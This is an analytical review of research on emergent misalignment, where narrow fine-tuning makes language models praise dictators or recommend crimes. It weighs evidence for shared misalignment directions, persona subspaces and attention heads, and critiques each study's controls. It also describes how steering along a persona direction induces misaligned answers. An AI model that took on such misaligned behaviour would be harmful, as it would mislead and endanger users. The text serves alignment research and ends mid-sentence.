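Developers often adapt a finished chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Other researchers later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

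Such narrow training might have broad effects because it moves the model along one direction that influences behaviour on many topics.

### A direction shared by several fine-tuned models

The best-known evidence for this idea comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which extracted a difference-in-means direction from each of several misaligned models. In Nadaf's account, directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer cut that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data with different adapters removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

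The transfer results are hard to attribute to chance, but they come from a narrow range of models. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the study covered only the Qwen2.5 family. Soligo and colleagues noted that one effective direction does not rule out a more complex, multi-dimensional representation.

High cosines and successful transfer could arise without a shared mechanism. Suppose medical training changes one part of a network and financial training changes another, but both changes raise the same score, which a shared readout in later layers turns into misaligned answers. Directions extracted after this score is computed would be similar, and ablating either one would restore aligned answers in both models.

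One of the study's own measurements is consistent with this. In a model with a very small adapter, the vector that the adapter wrote to the residual stream had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Later layers must therefore have done much of the conversion of the adapter's output into misalignment. Removing the small component along that direction from the adapter still lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%.

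### What the experimental set-up makes similar

Most of these studies train *low-rank adapters*, or LoRA. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns, the correction has rank at most $r$. For an input $x$, it adds the vector $B(Ax)$ to the output, and this vector always lies in the span of those columns. With $r = 1$, the added vector is always a multiple of a single vector. If a researcher puts a single rank-1 adapter in a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the activation shift just after it will have rank 1 for every set of prompts, whether the training content was harmful or harmless.

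This limit weakens quickly as adapters get larger. With rank-32 adapters on both of the matrices that write to the residual stream in each of 24 layers, the direct additions could span 1,536 dimensions. Later layers can also turn a one-dimensional change into a more complicated one. Low rank also doesn't explain why two models would end up with the same direction, since two random vectors with 5,120 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

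The training method can still affect which direction a model moves in. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Rank-32 adapters caused broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did not. The cosine between the activation shift and a misalignment direction went from +0.17 with a rank-1 adapter to −0.10 with full fine-tuning. With an independent probe, the full fine-tuning value became positive, but the order of the methods stayed the same. Because the fully fine-tuned model was not broadly misaligned, the comparison doesn't show how many dimensions misalignment would occupy without the adapter's rank limit.

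In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters and tracked the cosine similarity between successive versions of the adapter matrices during training. These similarities also need a null for comparison, because successive versions share almost all of their training.

Directions from two fine-tuned models can also be similar because the models share a base model. Suppose both models read the same misaligned and aligned answers, and a researcher computes each model's direction as the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of answer. The base model would already respond differently to them, and that difference would be part of both directions. If it is twice as long as the change each fine-tuning adds, and the base difference and the two changes are all at right angles to one another, the two directions have a cosine of 0.8 even though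 the changes have nothing in common. Computing the same difference in the base model would show how much of the similarity was there before fine-tuning.

Subtracting the base model's activations removes this shared part but not every common effect. Nadaf compared activation shifts in three misaligned models and found a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions. Random adapters of matching size on the same base model had a similarity of 0.16, far above the 0.014 expected for unrelated vectors. Removing a component common to all the shifts lowered the random adapters' similarity to 0.11 and left the misaligned models' similarity at 0.90. Adapter size and the common base model therefore explain little of the similarity between the misaligned models. But the random adapters are untrained, so this comparison does not rule out changes that any training on advice would make, such as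 a different tone or length.

Harmless fine-tuning on the same prompts would be a better comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides such controls for 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, using the same training settings and random seed for both models in each pair. Models trained on the harmless versions showed almost no misalignment. Comparing activation shifts within each pair would help separate misalignment from the general effects of training.

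The third source of similarity is the judge, a language model that classifies answers as misaligned or not. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. If a researcher averages activations only over those answers, the resulting direction depends partly on the judge. Suppose one model's bad answers express greed or contempt for people, another's express recklessness or contempt, and the judge reliably flags only contempt. The two averages would then look alike because the judge had filtered out the answers that differed.

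The cut-off can greatly affect the misalignment rate. In Nadaf's main experiment, the judge gave more than four fifths of the untreated model's answers a score of 20 or 30, so the rate depended largely on which of the two scores it gave. For one set of 700 answers, the rate also varied from 45% to 58% depending on how Nadaf averaged over questions and whether answers close to the training topic counted.

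### When the training data change format

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared direction extends beyond advice and ordinary conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B on several datasets, including one of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code while keeping the content.

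| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

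In the Qwen comparisons, format affected the similarity between directions more than content did. Medical advice and musical taste gave similar directions when both were conversations, but medical content written as code gave a direction less similar to the one from medical conversations. Noise may have lowered some of the cosines, because changing the format also cut misalignment by about half on average, which may have left fewer misaligned answers for estimating the directions. A split-half ceiling, the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the same data, would help show how much noise lowered the cosines.

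An ablation experiment makes noise a less likely explanation. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. If the two models shared a single misalignment direction, removing it would have lowered the rate in both cases. Removing random directions would be a useful comparison, to check whether any similar disturbance raises the rate.

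Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads more to questions that are closer to the training data. They measured this distance in the base model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, its rank correlation with the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. Models given a system prompt to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on a general evil character.

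### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Nadaf took the opposite view, that narrow training uses a representation of character, or persona, that the model already has. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the model write a neutral answer and then read it twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and harmful and once after one describing the writer as careful and helpful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the writer.

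Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, with 12 pairs of descriptions in each. Stacking the differences from 24 layers gave 288 vectors per domain, and Nadaf used a singular value decomposition to find the four strongest directions. Nadaf chose the number four in advance, so it does not measure the dimension of the persona. The largest component accounted for 43% to 50% of the total squared length. The 288 vectors also came from only 12 answers, and vectors from neighbouring layers are often similar.

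To compare two domains, let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning their subspaces. The overlap is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $k/d$. This gives an *analytic null*, calculated without simulation, of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times as large.

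That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because beating random subspaces is easy when the researcher gives the model similar instructions in every domain. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, had an overlap of 0.801 between domains, about 1,025 times the null, and contrasts in topic had an overlap of 0.455, or 582 times the null. A more informative test combined the domains into eight dimensions for each contrast, then compared the persona subspace with the style and topic subspaces. The overlap was 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, so the persona subspace is mostly distinct from both.

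#### Projection during fine-tuning

In the main experiment, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning, then turned the projection off before testing the model. The table compares this experiment with several variations, each with its own baseline.

| What Nadaf removed | Misaligned answers | Without the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% |
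| Random subspace of equal rank, during fine-tuning | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace, from weight updates only | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace, from the finished model as it answered | 17.7% | 27.9% |

The first result is based on 2,100 answers to 83 questions, from three training runs. A sign-flip test on the change in average alignment score gave a corrected p-value of 0.0017 for the persona subspace and 0.53 for the random one. These p-values account for variation between questions but not between random subspaces, because Nadaf drew only one. That random subspace also contained far less of the activations' variation than the persona subspace, and Nadaf did not run a control that contained a similar amount.

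The projection also prevented the narrow behaviour. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on its training topic about 90% of the time without the projection and never with it. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether the projection removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

The model may also have learned to give bad advice only when the projection is on, because it was trained with the projection and tested without it. Suppose the model gives reckless advice when a score is above zero, and the persona subspace normally contributes −3. Projection sets this contribution to zero, so fine-tuning only has to add 1 elsewhere to make the advice reckless. Without the projection, the −3 returns, the score becomes −2, and the model is cautious on every topic. Testing it with the projection still on would reveal the bad advice.

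Removing the subspace from the finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or removing the subspace at three layers may be too weak an intervention. Removing the subspace from the weight updates had almost no effect, which suggests that training can produce misalignment without writing directly to the subspace. Both results fit the subspace being a shared readout better than it being a single mechanism that all the misalignment depends on.

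Nadaf also steered the original model along the leading persona direction at each of the three layers. Misaligned answers rose to as much as 45% while almost all replies stayed coherent, and a random vector of equal length did not have this effect. Steering along this direction can therefore cause misalignment, but the direction came from prompts describing a harmful writer, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning uses it.

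Drake and Eberstadt used a similar projection in models of two other sizes and with a different training method. According to Nadaf, misalignment fell in both. However, steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They attribute this increase to training compensating for the steering.

#### The assistant direction as a rival explanation

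The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that distinguishes the model's usual assistant character from other characters (mean cosine 0.565). Projection might therefore work by disturbing the assistant's behaviour in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests a related account, in which narrow fine-tuning weakens directions that support safe behaviour across many domains.

Nadaf tested the rival explanation by making the persona subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeating the projection. Misalignment was again 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with 34.0 for the untreated model. The effect therefore does not depend on removing the component along this one assistant direction. But assistant behaviour may involve more than one direction, and the result does not show what removing the assistant direction alone would do. Tests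 of general ability would also help, since fluent answers do not prove that the model is otherwise intact.

#### The first training step

Nadaf used another sign-flip test to check whether the push towards misalignment is present from the start. For each test question, Nadaf took the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and calculated how fast the first training step would raise this difference. Nadaf did this for training on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational.

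Insecure code had the larger effect on 69% of the 75 questions. None of 10,000 random sign patterns gave an average difference as large, so the p-value was about 0.0001. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. A first training step on ordinary, harmless conversations raised the measure more than insecure code did. After full training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational versions.

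The test shows that the framing of the code affects the first step. It provides little evidence about the persona subspace, because the measure uses answer probabilities and does not involve the subspace.

In a later comparison, training on harmful data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 on average, and training on a harmless mixture raised it by 115, so most of the increase was not specific to harmful data. But the models gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on the harmful data and 1.0% of the time after training on the harmless mixture. Measuring only log-probabilities would miss most of this difference in behaviour.

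### Activation shifts on new questions

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured activations on prompts alone, so no judge decided which answers entered the averages. They calculated how fine-tuning shifted the activation for each prompt. They then tried to reconstruct the shifts on test questions from the average and main components of the shifts on training prompts.

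With 128 components, the reconstructed and real shifts had cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token. The cosine rose steadily with the number of components, so there is little reason to think that a few directions are enough. Some of the agreement comes from the average shift, which every reconstruction includes. If the average shift accounts for half of a test shift's squared length and the rest is perpendicular to it, the cosine is 0.71 with no components.

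They also asked whether a test question's shift is more predictable when its original activation overlaps more with those of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random vectors. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat because they capture nearly the same small share of every prompt's activation. The main components of activations from unrelated prompts would be a stronger baseline.

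The study supports the idea that fine-tuning affects similar prompts in similar ways. Harmless fine-tuning could do the same, so the overlap is not evidence of a shared misalignment mechanism. The activation experiments also covered only three combinations of model and data, all using adapters on Qwen models.

### Do the models share attention heads?

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components that misaligned models share, instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice and extracted a misalignment direction from each model. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activation towards the misalignment direction.

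Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models. If each list were an independent random choice from the 368 candidates, about 0.001 heads would be expected to appear in all three. The lists were not independent, though, because all three models came from one base model and their directions came from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

Haseeb and Tahir next tested whether the heads mattered by replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model. They then did the same with ten random sets that had equal numbers of heads in each layer.

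| Fine-tuned model | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets in every model, and coherence did not fall. With ten sets, the smallest possible p-value for one model is 1/11, or 0.09, and the test used only nine questions. The effect is large in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained, so other components must contribute.

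Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another, which recovered 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than similar directions are, because it shows that separate training runs changed the same components in partly interchangeable ways.

The random heads may still have been a weak control, because restoring the heads that fine-tuning changed most should undo more of its effects, whatever those effects are. A stricter control would use heads that changed just as much but did not push activations towards the misalignment direction. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a harmless medical fine-tune barely changed the preference between answers, but the harmless model had little misalignment to undo. Ranking the heads of several harmless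 fine-tunes in the same way would show whether the three shared heads are specific to misalignment or are heads that adapters tend to change in this model.
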